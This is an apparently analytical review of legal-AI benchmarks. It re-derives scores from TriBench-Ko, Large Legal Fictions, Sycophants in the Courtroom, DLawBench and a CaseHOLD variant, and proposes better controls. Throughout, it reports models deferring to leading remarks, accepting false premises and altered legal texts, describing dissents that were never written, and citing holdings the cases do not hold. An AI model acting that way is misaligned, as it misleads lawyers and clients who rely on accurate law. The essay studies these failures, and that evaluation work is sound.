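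GPT-4o has a slightly higher macro-F1 score for resisting overcompliance than kt-midm-2.0, a model from the Korean telecoms company KT. Yet for 19 per cent of the statements, whether GPT-4o answered correctly depended on the wording, compared with 1 per cent for KT's model. KT's model was often wrong, but almost always about the same statements regardless of wording. If overcompliance means shifting towards the user's view, KT's model showed very little of it.

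These shares are only a rough guide, since they combine the overcompliance items with the prompt-sensitivity items, which also come in two wordings. They also count cases where the leading remark moved a model from a wrong answer to a right one. A proper score would take the statements a model judged correctly under the neutral wording and report how many it got wrong after the remark.

Even that score would have made A.X-3.1-Light look better than it was, because the model never changed its answer. Its macro-F1 for overcompliance was 0.361, the lowest of the 13 models, so macro-F1 is the more useful warning here, although it is the cruder measure.

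Precedent retrieval and legal issue extraction were especially difficult. In precedent retrieval, the models on average answered 48.2 per cent of the overcompliance statements correctly under both wordings, while a program that always gave the more common correct answer would have scored 52 per cent. In legal issue extraction, the figures were 58.8 and 60 per cent. Scores this close to those of a constant answer are weak evidence of how pressure affects the models, because a leading remark can mislead a model only if it gets the neutral question right.

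### The omission scores and the overall yes rate

Omission had the lowest scores of the eight risks. Its mean macro-F1 was 0.450, below the score of about 0.50 expected from random guessing. KT's model had the best omission score, 0.614. GPT-5.4 scored 0.533 on omission and 0.933 on hallucination.

To see whether yes-bias might explain this, the researchers compared each model's balanced accuracy on omission with its share of yes answers over the whole test. These are five of the 13 models.

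| Model | Yes answers, whole test | Balanced accuracy, omission | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.507 | 0.581 | Retention failure more likely than yes-bias |
| kt-midm-2.0 | 0.435 | 0.624 | Relatively strong retention, slight no-bias |
| phi-4 | 0.581 | 0.543 | Both explanations plausible |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.709 | 0.533 | Yes-bias increasingly confuses the result |
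| A.X-3.1-Light | 1.000 | 0.500 | Impossible to separate the two |

Their interpretation of A.X-3.1-Light is clearly right. Its omission score contains no information about what it retained. It got the same macro-F1, 0.331, on hallucination, and that number depends only on the proportions of yes and no in the answer key. Llama-3.1-8B's score is nearly as uninformative, because the model answered yes 96.8 per cent of the time.

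About half of GPT-5.4's answers were yes, as were about half of the correct answers, so it had no overall lean. The researchers infer from this that its omission errors are probably retention failures. But the overall rate is an average over eight risks and four tasks, so a model could answer yes to most omission statements, lean towards no elsewhere, and still end up near 50 per cent. In Braun's study of questions about legal texts, Llama-3.1-8B leaned strongly towards yes on one task and towards no on another.

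The researchers also apply their rule unevenly. They attribute Ministral-3-8B's errors mainly to retention failure and call phi-4 a mixed case, although Ministral-3-8B had a slightly higher yes rate (0.588) than phi-4 (0.581).

### Reconstructing the answers on omission

The paper does not report recall on yes and recall on no for the omission statements alone, but both can be calculated from its scores, assuming the researchers pooled all 180 omission answers before calculating macro-F1. The counts that follow are reconstructed on that assumption.

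A.X-3.1-Light provides the starting point. A model that always says yes has an F1 of 0 for the no answers. If p is the share of statements whose correct answer is yes, its F1 for the yes answers is 2p/(1 + p), so

macro-F1 = p/(1 + p)

Its score of 0.331 gives a p of 0.495, or 89 statements out of 180. The other 91 have the correct answer no.

The published accuracy of GPT-5.4 on these statements is 0.578, which means 104 right answers and 76 wrong ones. If it was right on 80 of the 89 yes statements and 24 of the 91 no statements, then:

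recall on yes = 80/89 = 0.90, and recall on no = 24/91 = 0.26

balanced accuracy = (0.899 + 0.264)/2 = 0.581

F1 for yes = 160/(160 + 76) = 0.678, and F1 for no = 48/(48 + 76) = 0.387

macro-F1 = (0.678 + 0.387)/2 = 0.533

Both results match the paper, and no other split of the 104 right answers reproduces both. The same method gives whole-number counts that match the published macro-F1 and balanced accuracy of all 13 models. For the five models with the highest yes rates, the published accuracy differs from the reconstructed one by up to 1.3 percentage points, so the paper's tables may not all treat every answer the same way. The dataset and code are public, so anyone can rerun a model and check the counts directly.

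| Model | Yes rate, whole test (published) | Yes rate, omission | Recall on yes, omission | Recall on no, omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.507 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.515 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.521 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| kt-midm-2.0 | 0.435 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.709 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
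| A.X-3.1-Light | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On this reconstruction, GPT-5.4 answered yes to 82 per cent of the omission statements, so we can infer very little about these answers from its balanced overall rate. Even KT's model, which leaned towards answering no on the test as a whole, answered yes to 65 per cent.

### Three explanations for a wrong yes

A high yes rate on omission statements does not prove yes-bias, because a model that fails to detect omissions will also mistake incomplete summaries for complete ones and answer yes to both. We need to compare this rate with the yes rate on another kind of statement to separate the two explanations.

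The 180 hallucination statements offer a better check for general yes-bias. Because A.X-3.1-Light scored 0.331 on them too, they must have the same mix of correct answers, 89 yes and 91 no. GPT-5.4 made about 12 errors on this set. Even if all 12 were incorrect yes answers, it rejected 79 of the 91 statements with invented content, compared with 24 of the 91 incomplete ones. A habit of saying yes to everything would have affected both sets. So the researchers were right that general yes-bias does not explain GPT-5.4's omission score, though the overall yes rate was poor evidence for that conclusion.

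The researchers called GPT-4o's errors mixed, with some yes-bias possible, but the comparison also makes this model's pattern clearer. It made about 28 errors on hallucination, so it rejected at least 63 of the 91 invented statements, but it rejected only 17 of the 91 incomplete ones. Any yes-bias can therefore explain only part of its trouble with omission.

Retention failure is one explanation for the remaining gap. Another is that GPT-5.4 leans towards yes only when it is unsure. Huang found that a lean appears mainly when a model is close to undecided. Whether a missing paragraph matters is often harder to decide than whether a court upheld or overturned a judgment. On this explanation, GPT-5.4 detects something odd about the summary but accepts it because it is unsure.

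A third possibility is that the model answered a different question from the one the researchers intended. In the questions printed in the paper for summaries of the mortgage judgment, the model has to say whether the summary is accurate. Many lawyers would call a summary accurate if it reported the outcome correctly but left out the reasons. If the omission items use the same wording, GPT-5.4 may have detected the missing rebuttal and still answered yes. The general instruction to all models, to say yes if the statement is "appropriate", barely reduces the ambiguity. A missing rebuttal makes a summary worse for a judge who has to apply the case, but a model can't infer that standard from the word "accurate".

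An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by reversing the question for the same 180 statements ("Does this leave out anything a court would need?"), then asking each model that answers yes to name what is missing. A model that approved the mortgage summary but then named the missing rebuttal did not have a retention failure.

### The best score on omission

KT's model had the highest omission score, and the researchers credit it with relatively strong retention. The reconstruction suggests that most of its advantage over GPT-5.4 comes from a stricter cutoff for accepting statements. It rejected 19 more of the incomplete statements than GPT-5.4 did (43 against 24), but also 11 more of the statements it should have accepted (20 against 9). Its sensitivity on the bell-curve measure, d′, is 0.69 and GPT-5.4's is 0.64, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 180 statements.

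A court may still want a stricter cutoff. If a clerk rereads the original whenever the model rejects a summary, a needless rejection takes a few minutes of the clerk's time, while a missed gap can end up in a judgment. By these counts, KT's model is the better choice unless a needless rejection does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a missed gap. But buying it in the belief that it understands judgments better would be a mistake.

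Financial News (2025) reported that a consortium led by KT had won a contract worth 14.5 billion won to build an AI platform for the Korean Supreme Court over about four years. The winning proposal included a specialised legal model based on the second generation of KT's own language model, which includes kt-midm-2.0. The specialised model may behave differently, but the court could use the same 180 statements to test whether specialisation improved the model's reading or only moved its cutoff for judging a statement true.

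### Precedents: the hardest combination

Omission in precedent retrieval was the hardest combination of task and risk, with a mean macro-F1 of 0.293. The models' average accuracy was 0.332. Always giving the more common correct answer would have scored 0.760, and guessing at random would have scored 0.50. The models scored so far below chance that they must have been making the same kind of error repeatedly.

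This set has 50 statements, so a baseline of 0.760 means that 38 have one correct answer and 12 have the other. The paper doesn't state which answer is more common. If it is "no", a model that always answers "yes" scores 12 out of 50, or 0.24, which is not far below the average of 0.332.

The reconstruction indicates that the correct answer to 38 of the 50 precedent statements is no. Every model except KT's wrongly answered no to at most nine of the 180 omission statements. If the correct answer to 38 of the precedent statements had been yes, each of those 12 models would have got at least 29 of the 50 right, or 0.58, and the average could not have been as low as 0.332. The average model made about 33 errors on the 50 statements, and in at least 27 of them it answered yes when the correct answer was no.

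This creates a problem for the researchers' conclusion that models are more prone to miss critical precedents than to include irrelevant ones. Their appendix defines an omission in this task as failing to recognise a relevant connection between two cases. If the statement is "this case is relevant", a model that misses the connection answers no. But the models erred by answering yes, which under that wording would mean accepting irrelevant cases.

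The conclusion holds only if answering yes means approving something incomplete, such as a list of precedents with an important one removed. That would fit the paper's general method for writing omission items, but not its appendix. Until someone settles this by checking the wording of the 50 statements, 0.293 is weak evidence that models overlook precedents.

Something specific to the omission statements produced the extra yes answers, since the models did not approve everything in this task. On the prompt-sensitivity statements for precedent retrieval, where the baseline was also 0.760, they averaged 0.597 even though they had to be right under both wordings.

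The models' difficulty with incomplete texts extends beyond precedent retrieval, although their average of 0.450 for omission probably overstates it. Precedent retrieval contains 38 of the 91 statements with the correct answer no. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 67 of the 91, so even if it accepted all 38 from precedent retrieval, it also accepted at least 29 of the 53 in the other three tasks. In summarisation, where an omission item is easiest to interpret, the models averaged 0.600 against a baseline of 0.582.

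### How far the results reach

The omission scores rest on only 36 source items, ten of them from precedent retrieval and five from evidence analysis. If the 180 statements were independent, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's accuracy of 0.578 would be about ±7 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because a model's answers to the five statements about one judgment tend to be right or wrong together. KT's model beat GPT-5.4 by eight statements, and a different sample of judgments could easily reverse their order. But chance in the choice of cases is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's gap between omission and hallucination, which is about 64 statements out of 180.

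The results also cover only 13 models, none of them from Anthropic. Most were small, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Stronger models have appeared since, and only rerunning the test would show whether they notice more gaps. The test also demands one-word answers, which show little of what a modern model could find by reasoning at length before it replies. Someone who pastes a judgment into a legal assistant would normally get paragraphs of explanation.

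Approving a text is a different task from writing one, so the omission scores may not reflect how often these models would leave material out of their own summaries. A model that fails to notice a missing rebuttal in someone else's summary might include it in its own, because it would be working from the judgment rather than from a text that looks finished. A model that notices the omission might also make the same one when it writes. The scores are most relevant to the now common practice of using one model to check another's writing. On these figures, GPT-5.4 would be good at catching invented content but would approve about three-quarters of the incomplete texts.

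Finally, a model in *TriBench-Ko* can't answer that it lacks the information to decide. Even a model that can detect this has to choose yes or no, and its guess counts the same as a confident answer. The missing option matters for the third form of overcompliance, a conclusion without sufficient grounds. Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026), in *CALRK-Bench*, found that recent models also do poorly when they have to judge whether the information about a Korean case is sufficient.

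## Experiments with false premises and one-sided accounts

A false premise is part of the question, so any direct answer accepts it, whereas the questions in *TriBench-Ko* make sense without the leading remarks that accompany them. Researchers have planted such errors in the wording of a question, in the legal text supplied with it, and in the story a client tells. The right response is fairly clear when the error is in the question, but it is less clear when the error is in the legal text or the client's story, and those scores are harder to interpret.

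### Dissents that nobody wrote

In an early experiment, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested how four models from 2023 responded to questions containing a false premise. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but the experiment has a scoring problem that can arise in any test of false premises.

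The researchers asked models what a named judge had argued in a dissent, which is an opinion disagreeing with the majority. The case and the judge were real, but the judge had not written a dissent in that case. The researchers asked this about 1,000 Supreme Court cases and 1,000 federal appeals court cases. They also asked in what year the Supreme Court had overruled one of its own decisions, using decisions it had never overruled. A model failed if it described a dissent or named a year, and passed otherwise.

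The researchers also asked the overruling question, in the same words, about 279 decisions that the Court really had overruled. The last column of the table shows how often each model gave the right year.

| Model | Described a false dissent, Supreme Court | Described a false dissent, appeals courts | Gave a year for a false overruling | Gave the right year for a real overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
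| GPT-4 | 69% | 84% | 53% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 41% | 82% | 8% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 14% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on dissents and worse on overrulings. Dahl and colleagues suggest that models accepted false overrulings more often on average than false dissents because the overruling question is more complex. The wording may also have contributed. The overruling question ended with "Provide the year only", so a model had to disobey an instruction to object to the premise. The dissent question had no such restriction.

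The researchers treat the acceptance of these premises as a kind of sycophancy, but much of it was probably due to ignorance. When they asked who wrote the majority opinion in a Supreme Court case, GPT-4 gave a wrong name 80 per cent of the time. A model that doesn't know who wrote the majority opinion is unlikely to know who dissented. It should say that it doesn't know. Describing a dissent anyway is overcompliance, but it isn't evidence that the model deferred to the user. The researchers didn't ask a neutral question, such as "Did this judge dissent?", which could have distinguished deference from ignorance.

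### How Llama 2 passed

Llama 2 accepted almost no false premises, but Dahl and colleagues noticed that it often rejected the question about a dissent by falsely claiming that the case or the judge did not exist. They counted these replies as successful rejections because other parts of their study already measured that kind of error. Llama 2's low acceptance rate may therefore overstate how careful it was compared with the other three models.

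Under this rule, a program that answered "There is no such case" to every question would get a perfect score. Similarly, a model could tell the tenant that her state has no law on notice periods. It would not have accepted her premise about the 30 days, but she still would not learn that she can stay.

Llama 2's answers about real overrulings are a partial check on whether it could tell a true premise from a false one, and they don't show that it could. It gave the right year for about 8 of the 279. It may have denied nearly every overruling, real or not, or it may have accepted the real ones and got the years wrong. Only the second would mean it could tell the difference. The published error rate combines wrong years with denials, so we can't tell which happened.

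PaLM 2 had the opposite tendency. It named an overruling year for every decision that the Court had never overruled. This tendency did not lower its score on the real overrulings, where it came second, ahead of GPT-3.5.

Another test in the study was a more direct measure of the tendency to deny. The researchers asked whether a case was real, using both real cases and invented ones such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*. These are the results for the Supreme Court.

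| Model | Real cases accepted (recall on yes) | Invented cases rejected (recall on no) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.6% | 34% |
| PaLM 2 | 95% | 83% |
| Llama 2 | 70% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 had a strong yes-bias, which was worse for the trial courts, where it accepted 97 per cent of the invented cases. Dahl and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Llama 2 have the opposite bias and simply prefer to deny that any case exists. That goes too far for the results in the table, since Llama 2 accepted most of the real cases and none of the invented ones. (The invented ones may have been easy to spot, because a company called SolarFlare doesn't sound like a party to a nineteenth-century lawsuit.)

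However, the conclusion does fit Llama 2's behaviour in a second version of the test, with three worked examples before the question. There it denied the existence of practically all 15,000 real cases from the three levels of court. The last example had the answer "No", and the model may just have repeated it.

The false-premise questions came without worked examples, so the 70 per cent in the table is the more relevant figure. If Llama 2 denied that about 30 per cent of real cases existed when asked directly, that alone would not explain why it rejected every false dissent in the Supreme Court questions. Some rejections may have been correct, while others may have denied that the judge existed, rather than the case. The researchers describe the false denials as frequent but don't count them, so Llama 2's score of 0 per cent doesn't show how well it resisted false premises.

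### False law in an official style

Many legal assistants search for documents and answer from them, but those documents can be out of date or wrong. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) put the false premise in the document instead of the question. They used 1,127 questions on European Union law, each with four possible answers. Every question is about how one legal act affects another, for instance whether a later regulation repeals an earlier one completely or only in part.

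Each model answered under three conditions: from memory, with the genuine text of both acts, and with an altered text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and altered the texts. For each alteration, it received the question, the correct answer and instructions to lead the reader towards a wrong answer without stating it. It could change a date, the scope of a rule or the relation between two provisions, or add material that suggested a wrong reading.

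One question concerns the rules that governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. Under the genuine acts, a new regulation covers saithe while an older one still covers herring. The altered text adds the word "UNIFORM" to the new regulation's title, a clause applying the regulation to "all fishing voyages" completed after its publication, and a statement that it replaces all temporary arrangements. The provisions on herring are no longer in their original place. Anyone who relied on this text would conclude that the new regulation covers both fish.

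The models' instructions included a warning that details in the texts might be incomplete or misleading. These instructions were the same for the genuine and altered texts, so this comparison has a matched control, which the questions about dissents lacked.

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with genuine text | Correct with altered text | Citation Sycophancy Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 46.9 |
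| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 24.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 17.4 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 13.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |

With the altered text, every model except Llama-3.1 scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the alterations pulled the models towards wrong answers. On average, accuracy fell furthest on questions about acts that extend the validity of earlier acts. GPT-OSS 120B got 98.8 per cent of these questions right with the genuine text and 7.5 per cent with the altered text.

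GPT-OSS 20B did worse with a partly false file than with no file at all. When the researchers altered only a fifth of the text, it scored 35.7 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent from memory.

### Does scale make it worse?

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models resist false authority less well. They rely mainly on two indices, for which a lower value is meant to indicate weaker resistance. If G is a model's accuracy with the genuine text and A its accuracy with the altered text, the Citation Sycophancy Index in the table (as a percentage) is

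1 − (G − A)/(1 − A)

which simplifies to

(1 − G)/(1 − A)

The index is the model's error rate with the genuine text divided by its error rate with the altered text. A model can therefore get a lower index, and appear more sycophantic, just by making fewer mistakes with the genuine text. For example, the larger of the two Qwen models was more accurate than the smaller one with both the altered text (20.3 against 17.7 per cent) and the genuine text (86.1 against 79.8 per cent), but its lower index (17.4 against 24.5) makes it appear less resistant.

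The researchers' other index measures how far the altered text displaces what a model already knows. It has the same structure but uses accuracy from memory in place of G, so it penalizes models that know more law.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence for an effect of model size. Out of 1,127 questions with the altered text, GPT-OSS 120B got only three or four fewer right than GPT-OSS 20B, and the larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one. The rest of the trend comes from comparing models made by different companies, which differ in much more than size.

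The results do support the narrower conclusion that knowing the law gave the models very little protection against the altered text. GPT-OSS 120B answered 62.6 per cent of the questions correctly from memory and 13.4 per cent correctly with the altered text. The altered text therefore overturned at least 79 per cent of its correct answers (49.2 of 62.6 percentage points), even if every question it got right with that text was one it had also got right from memory. The same calculation gives at least 80 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and at least 32 per cent for Llama-3.1. Some of the correct answers from memory were lucky guesses, so these figures overstate how often the altered text overrode real knowledge.

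A more basic objection to calling this sycophancy is that the test may partly measure careful reading. A lawyer given only the altered fishing regulation would probably conclude that it covered herring, and we would say she had read it correctly. If the test does partly measure careful reading, we would expect the models that used the genuine text best to be the ones the altered text misled most, and this was generally the case. Llama-3.1 was misled least, but it also got nearly a third of the questions wrong when given the genuine text, so it may just have made less use of either text.

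We would want a legal assistant to notice that the text conflicts with what it remembers and to tell the user to check the official version. The multiple-choice format doesn't allow that reply, and neither does the yes-or-no format of *TriBench-Ko*.

The researchers also ran the same comparison in medicine, using exam questions and altered background passages, and argue that law is more vulnerable. But the results depend heavily on the model. The two GPT-OSS models still answered more than half of the medical questions correctly when given altered passages, while four of the other five models did worse in medicine than in law, including Llama-3.1, whose accuracy fell to 11.9 per cent.

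They also suggest that models trained to reason step by step may be especially prone to rationalising whatever text they receive. This is possible, but they ran the GPT-OSS models and Gemini with little reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether more reasoning would have improved or worsened the results.

### The client's account and the court's

A client's story usually mixes true statements, mistakes and legal theories, and the lawyer has to work out which is which. *DLawBench*, the benchmark in which models interview simulated clients and then write a memo, tests this with 461 disputes from published Chinese and American court opinions. For each dispute, legal experts wrote two versions of about 12 facts, one giving what the client believes and the other what the court found. The simulated client answers from the first version, and the graders see both.

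The two versions conflict on 3,800 of the 5,532 facts (69 per cent). A lawyer at a first meeting can't know what a court will find, so the experts also checked that each disputed belief could be discovered or reasonably inferred from the undisputed facts. The model has ten exchanges with the client before it must write the memo.

Zhang and colleagues look for a gap between two scores rather than reporting a rate of sycophancy. Fact coverage measures whether the relevant facts came up. Fact resolution measures whether the memo treats them correctly, which for a disputed fact means correcting the client's version or marking it as unproven. High coverage with low resolution suggests that the model accepted the client's account without testing it.

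A third score, issue resolution, measures how many of the experts' points of legal analysis the memo addresses. The table below shows six of the 26 models. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Model | Fact coverage | Fact resolution | Resolution ÷ coverage | Issue resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 0.70 | 0.541 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.732 | 0.518 | 0.71 | 0.425 |
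| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 0.73 | 0.348 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.504 | 0.66 | 0.331 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.805 | 0.441 | 0.55 | 0.257 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.102 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

The difference between coverage and resolution would be a poor measure. LegalOne-8B, a specialised legal model, has the smallest difference of all 26 models (0.10) because it gathered so few facts. The ratio of the two is a better measure, and it shows that Claude Opus 4.7 did best, while Grok-4.1-Fast gathered a great deal of the client's story but corrected much less of it.

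As a baseline, a program that copied the client's account word for word would cover every fact but be right only about the undisputed ones, so its fact resolution would be roughly 0.32. GPT-5.5 scored 0.583. Even if it handled every undisputed fact correctly, it must have corrected or qualified about 39 per cent of the disputed ones. It therefore did much more than repeat the client's account, although it may have mishandled up to 61 per cent of the disputed facts.

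Fact resolution falls when a model accepts the client's version of a fact, leaves the fact out of the memo, or doubts the client for the wrong reason. The gap therefore indicates that something went wrong between receiving the client's account and analysing it, but does not show that sycophancy was the cause.

A model with the opposite habit, calling everything the client said "unproven", could raise its score. Because most of the facts are disputed, it might get credit for some of them, depending on how strictly the graders read the court's version, which would repeat the Llama 2 problem. *DLawBench* could be used to check for this because it also includes undisputed facts, which a lawyer should accept. If fact resolution were reported separately for the two kinds of fact, a low score on disputed facts could reveal a model that accepts everything the client says, and a low score on undisputed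 facts could reveal one that doubts everything.

The panel of models used for grading matched legal experts on 95.5 per cent of 422 decisions about whether the interview covered the right questions and whether the memo addressed the right issues. That figure doesn't cover fact resolution, which the sycophancy test depends on.

### From the client's framing to missing issues

Accepting a premise can hide an issue even in a single reply, as with the advice to photograph the flat. In an interview, it also affects which facts the model gathers. A model that takes the tenant's move for granted will ask about the condition of the flat, the photographs and the receipts. These questions are sensible, but each uses up one of the ten exchanges. The model never asks about the notice, so when it writes the memo, it has no facts suggesting that the notice might be invalid.

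This omission is harder to repair than the incomplete summaries in *TriBench-Ko*, because nothing in the interview record shows that an issue is missing. In *TriBench-Ko*, the model had the whole judgment and could have found the missing passage by rereading it.

The scores give some support to this account. The benchmark also records how many of the experts' follow-up questions each model asked, and most models did much worse on this than on fact coverage. GLM-5.1 covered 77 per cent of the facts but asked only 36 per cent of the questions. It evidently picked up much of what clients volunteered but did not check it in the ways the experts wanted.

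GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally good at correcting the facts they had gathered, but GPT-5.5 asked 58 per cent of the experts' questions and Claude Opus 4.7 asked 36 per cent. GPT-5.5 then resolved far more of the issues. This also suggests that a model can be fairly sceptical about what a client says and still miss issues that the client never mentions.

However, asking more questions isn't enough to resolve more issues. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro asked slightly more of the experts' questions than Gemini-3.1-Pro (43 against 40 per cent) but resolved many fewer issues (0.268 against 0.425). Some omissions must therefore come from weak legal analysis after the interview, however the client frames the case.

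The simulated clients also varied in manner. Each case ran with a cooperative client, a dependent one who deferred to the lawyer, a withdrawn one who said little, and an adversarial one who challenged the lawyer. The models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones, while adversarial clients made much less difference. This suggests that giving in under pressure is not the models' main problem, since we would otherwise expect adversarial clients to cause the most trouble.

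Zhang and colleagues call it a paradox that models do worst with the clients who need the most guidance. This seems less surprising if the models depend on what clients choose to tell them. A withdrawn client says less than an adversarial one, so the model has to identify what is missing and ask about it.

None of this proves that the client's framing causes the omissions. Each client holds the same beliefs in all four versions of a case, so the benchmark doesn't show how the same model would respond to a client with no theory. Across the 26 models, those that gathered information well also reasoned well (correlation 0.94), but stronger models tend to be better at everything. A direct test would give the same model the same facts twice, once from a client who says "I have to move out" and once from a client who only describes the letter she received. If the model addressed the notice's validity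 only in the second memo, framing would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Good questions without any pushback

A 2026 study of moot-court simulators, whose first author is also called Zhang, found that a simulator can cover the issues in a case and still often fail to challenge the advocate. In these simulators, a language model plays the judge in a practice hearing and questions the advocate. Most of them covered more than 60 per cent of the issues that real justices had raised, but even the best challenged breaches of courtroom decorum less than 40 per cent of the time. The rate was below 10 per cent when an advocate was provocative or switched sides mid-argument.

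These simulators would look fairly good on the usual measure of omission, because a model can work out many of a judge's likely questions from the case itself, without responding to what the advocate has just said. In a client interview, the model learns about the case mostly from the client, whose account it needs to test, so failing to challenge the client is more likely to make it miss issues than failing to challenge an advocate.

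Some failures to challenge are more serious than others. A real judge may choose to ignore a rude remark, so silence after a provocation isn't always an error. Letting an advocate switch sides without comment is harder to excuse, because the judge's next question should depend on which side the advocate is arguing. A law student who practised with such a simulator might not learn that she had conceded her case, even if the simulator asked useful questions about it.

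The rates would also be more informative if reported with a false-alarm rate. A simulator that rebuked every advocate would score 100 per cent on all these tests, just as a model that denied the existence of every case would have scored 100 per cent on the false dissents.

### Designing a better test

A sound test of false premises needs matched questions with true premises. The tenant's message, "I got 30 days' notice, so I must leave," should be paired with one in which she got 60 days' notice and the notice was otherwise valid. The two messages should differ only in the number, and the model should reject the 30-day premise and accept the 60-day one.

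The evaluator should then score separately whether the model rejected the premise and whether it stated the correct law. Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 questions of each kind about different statutes.

| Model | Rejects the false premise | Accepts the true premise | States the correct law after a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that tends to deny | 98 | 5 | 4 |
| One that tends to agree | 6 | 97 | 5 |
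| One that knows most of the statutes | 74 | 92 | 70 |

If we counted only the first column, as Dahl and colleagues did, the model that tends to deny would rank first. If we average the first two columns, that model and the one that tends to agree both score 51.5, while the third model scores 83. The last column shows which model would have helped the users who were wrong about the law.

To separate deference from missing knowledge, the evaluator also has to ask a neutral question about each statute, such as "How much notice must a landlord give?" Suppose the third model answers 80 of these correctly, and accepts the false premise for 10 of those 80 statutes and for 16 of the other 20. In 10 of its 26 failures, the model deferred to the user even though it could answer the neutral question correctly. In the other 16, it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, so better training against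 sycophancy would probably do little good unless it also taught the model to express uncertainty.

The instructions must allow the model to correct a false premise. "Provide the year only" prevents this, as does a multiple-choice question whose four answers all assume that the text is genuine. Reminding the model to look for errors causes a different problem, because it may then report errors that don't exist. The true-premise questions would reveal this if the evaluator gives the same reminder with them as with the false-premise questions.

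Tests with altered documents need an equivalent control. The genuine texts that Molfetta and colleagues used show whether a model can read the law, but a model that can flag suspicious documents might also flag genuine ones. The test should therefore include genuine provisions that look odd, such as a statute with an unusually short notice period for one type of lease. A useful assistant would query the altered provision and accept the odd but genuine one, or at least suggest checking both against the official text.

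Researchers have also tested commercial legal research tools with false-premise questions. In these tools, the model can search for the case before it answers. The same controls apply to these tests. A question that only lacks a fact needs a different test, because it contains nothing false for the model to reject.

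## Experiments in which the correct authority is missing

Unlike a false premise, a set of search results that lacks the right case gives the model nothing to contradict. Suppose the tenant's lawyer wants authority that a notice of 30 days instead of 60 is void, and a search tool returns five real decisions, none of which holds this. The useful reply is that none of them fits. A model that offers the closest one has drawn a conclusion without sufficient grounds, and the lawyer may cite a real case for something it does not hold.

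Demir tested ten models in this situation in October 2026. Four of them, including Jev, return probabilities instead of text, which makes it possible to adjust how readily they answer.

### A citation with its holding removed

American courts often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses that gives the cited case's holding, the legal point it decided. CaseHOLD, a dataset drawn from US court opinions, blanks out this note, and the model must choose which of five holdings the court wrote there. The four wrong options are similarly worded holdings from other citations. The standard test always includes the right answer, and larger models tend to do better on it. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) reported a macro-F1 of 0.744 for GPT-4o.

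Demir added a sixth option to all 5,314 test items, stating that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 randomly chosen items, he replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from elsewhere in the test, so "none" became the correct answer. The other 3,644 items kept their correct holding and served as a control, which the questions about false dissents lacked, because a model that always answers "none" would get them all wrong.

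One item comes from an opinion in which the court declines to introduce, at a late stage, a remedy that in hindsight looks better for the appellant. The court cites *In re Bernal*, a 2000 federal appeals decision. The options include holdings on suppression of evidence, prison conditions and retroactive awards of benefits. Option C, the replacement, treats a remedy pursued too late like a claim raised too late. All six text-generating models chose C, and three of the four probability models chose "none".

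Option C fits the passage quite well, and a lawyer who had never read *Bernal* might choose it too. The right response would be to open the case, which the models could not do. They were also asked which holding the court gave, which suggests that one of the options is right. Demir's procedure matches words rather than legal meaning, so a few replacements may state the same point as the holdings they replaced. Some wrong picks are therefore more forgivable than others, but this can hardly explain the differences between models, since they all faced the same items.

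### Wrong picks and false abstentions

The probability models are called System One decision models, after Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Developers build them on large language models, but a user gives them a text and a question with fixed options, and they return a probability for each option. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026. Jev can also place a text on a rubric or give the probability that a statement is true, according to *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026).

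For each of the seven models in the table, the wrong-pick rate covers the 1,670 items with no correct holding on the list, and the false-abstention rate covers the 3,644 items with one. The last column, calculated from Demir's figures, is the share of all 5,314 items on which the model cited a wrong holding, including items where the correct holding was on the list.

| Model | Type | Wrong picks | False abstentions | Wrong citations, all items |
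|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 37.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 81.1% | 2.6% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48.5% |
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18.1% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 25.7% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 19.9% |
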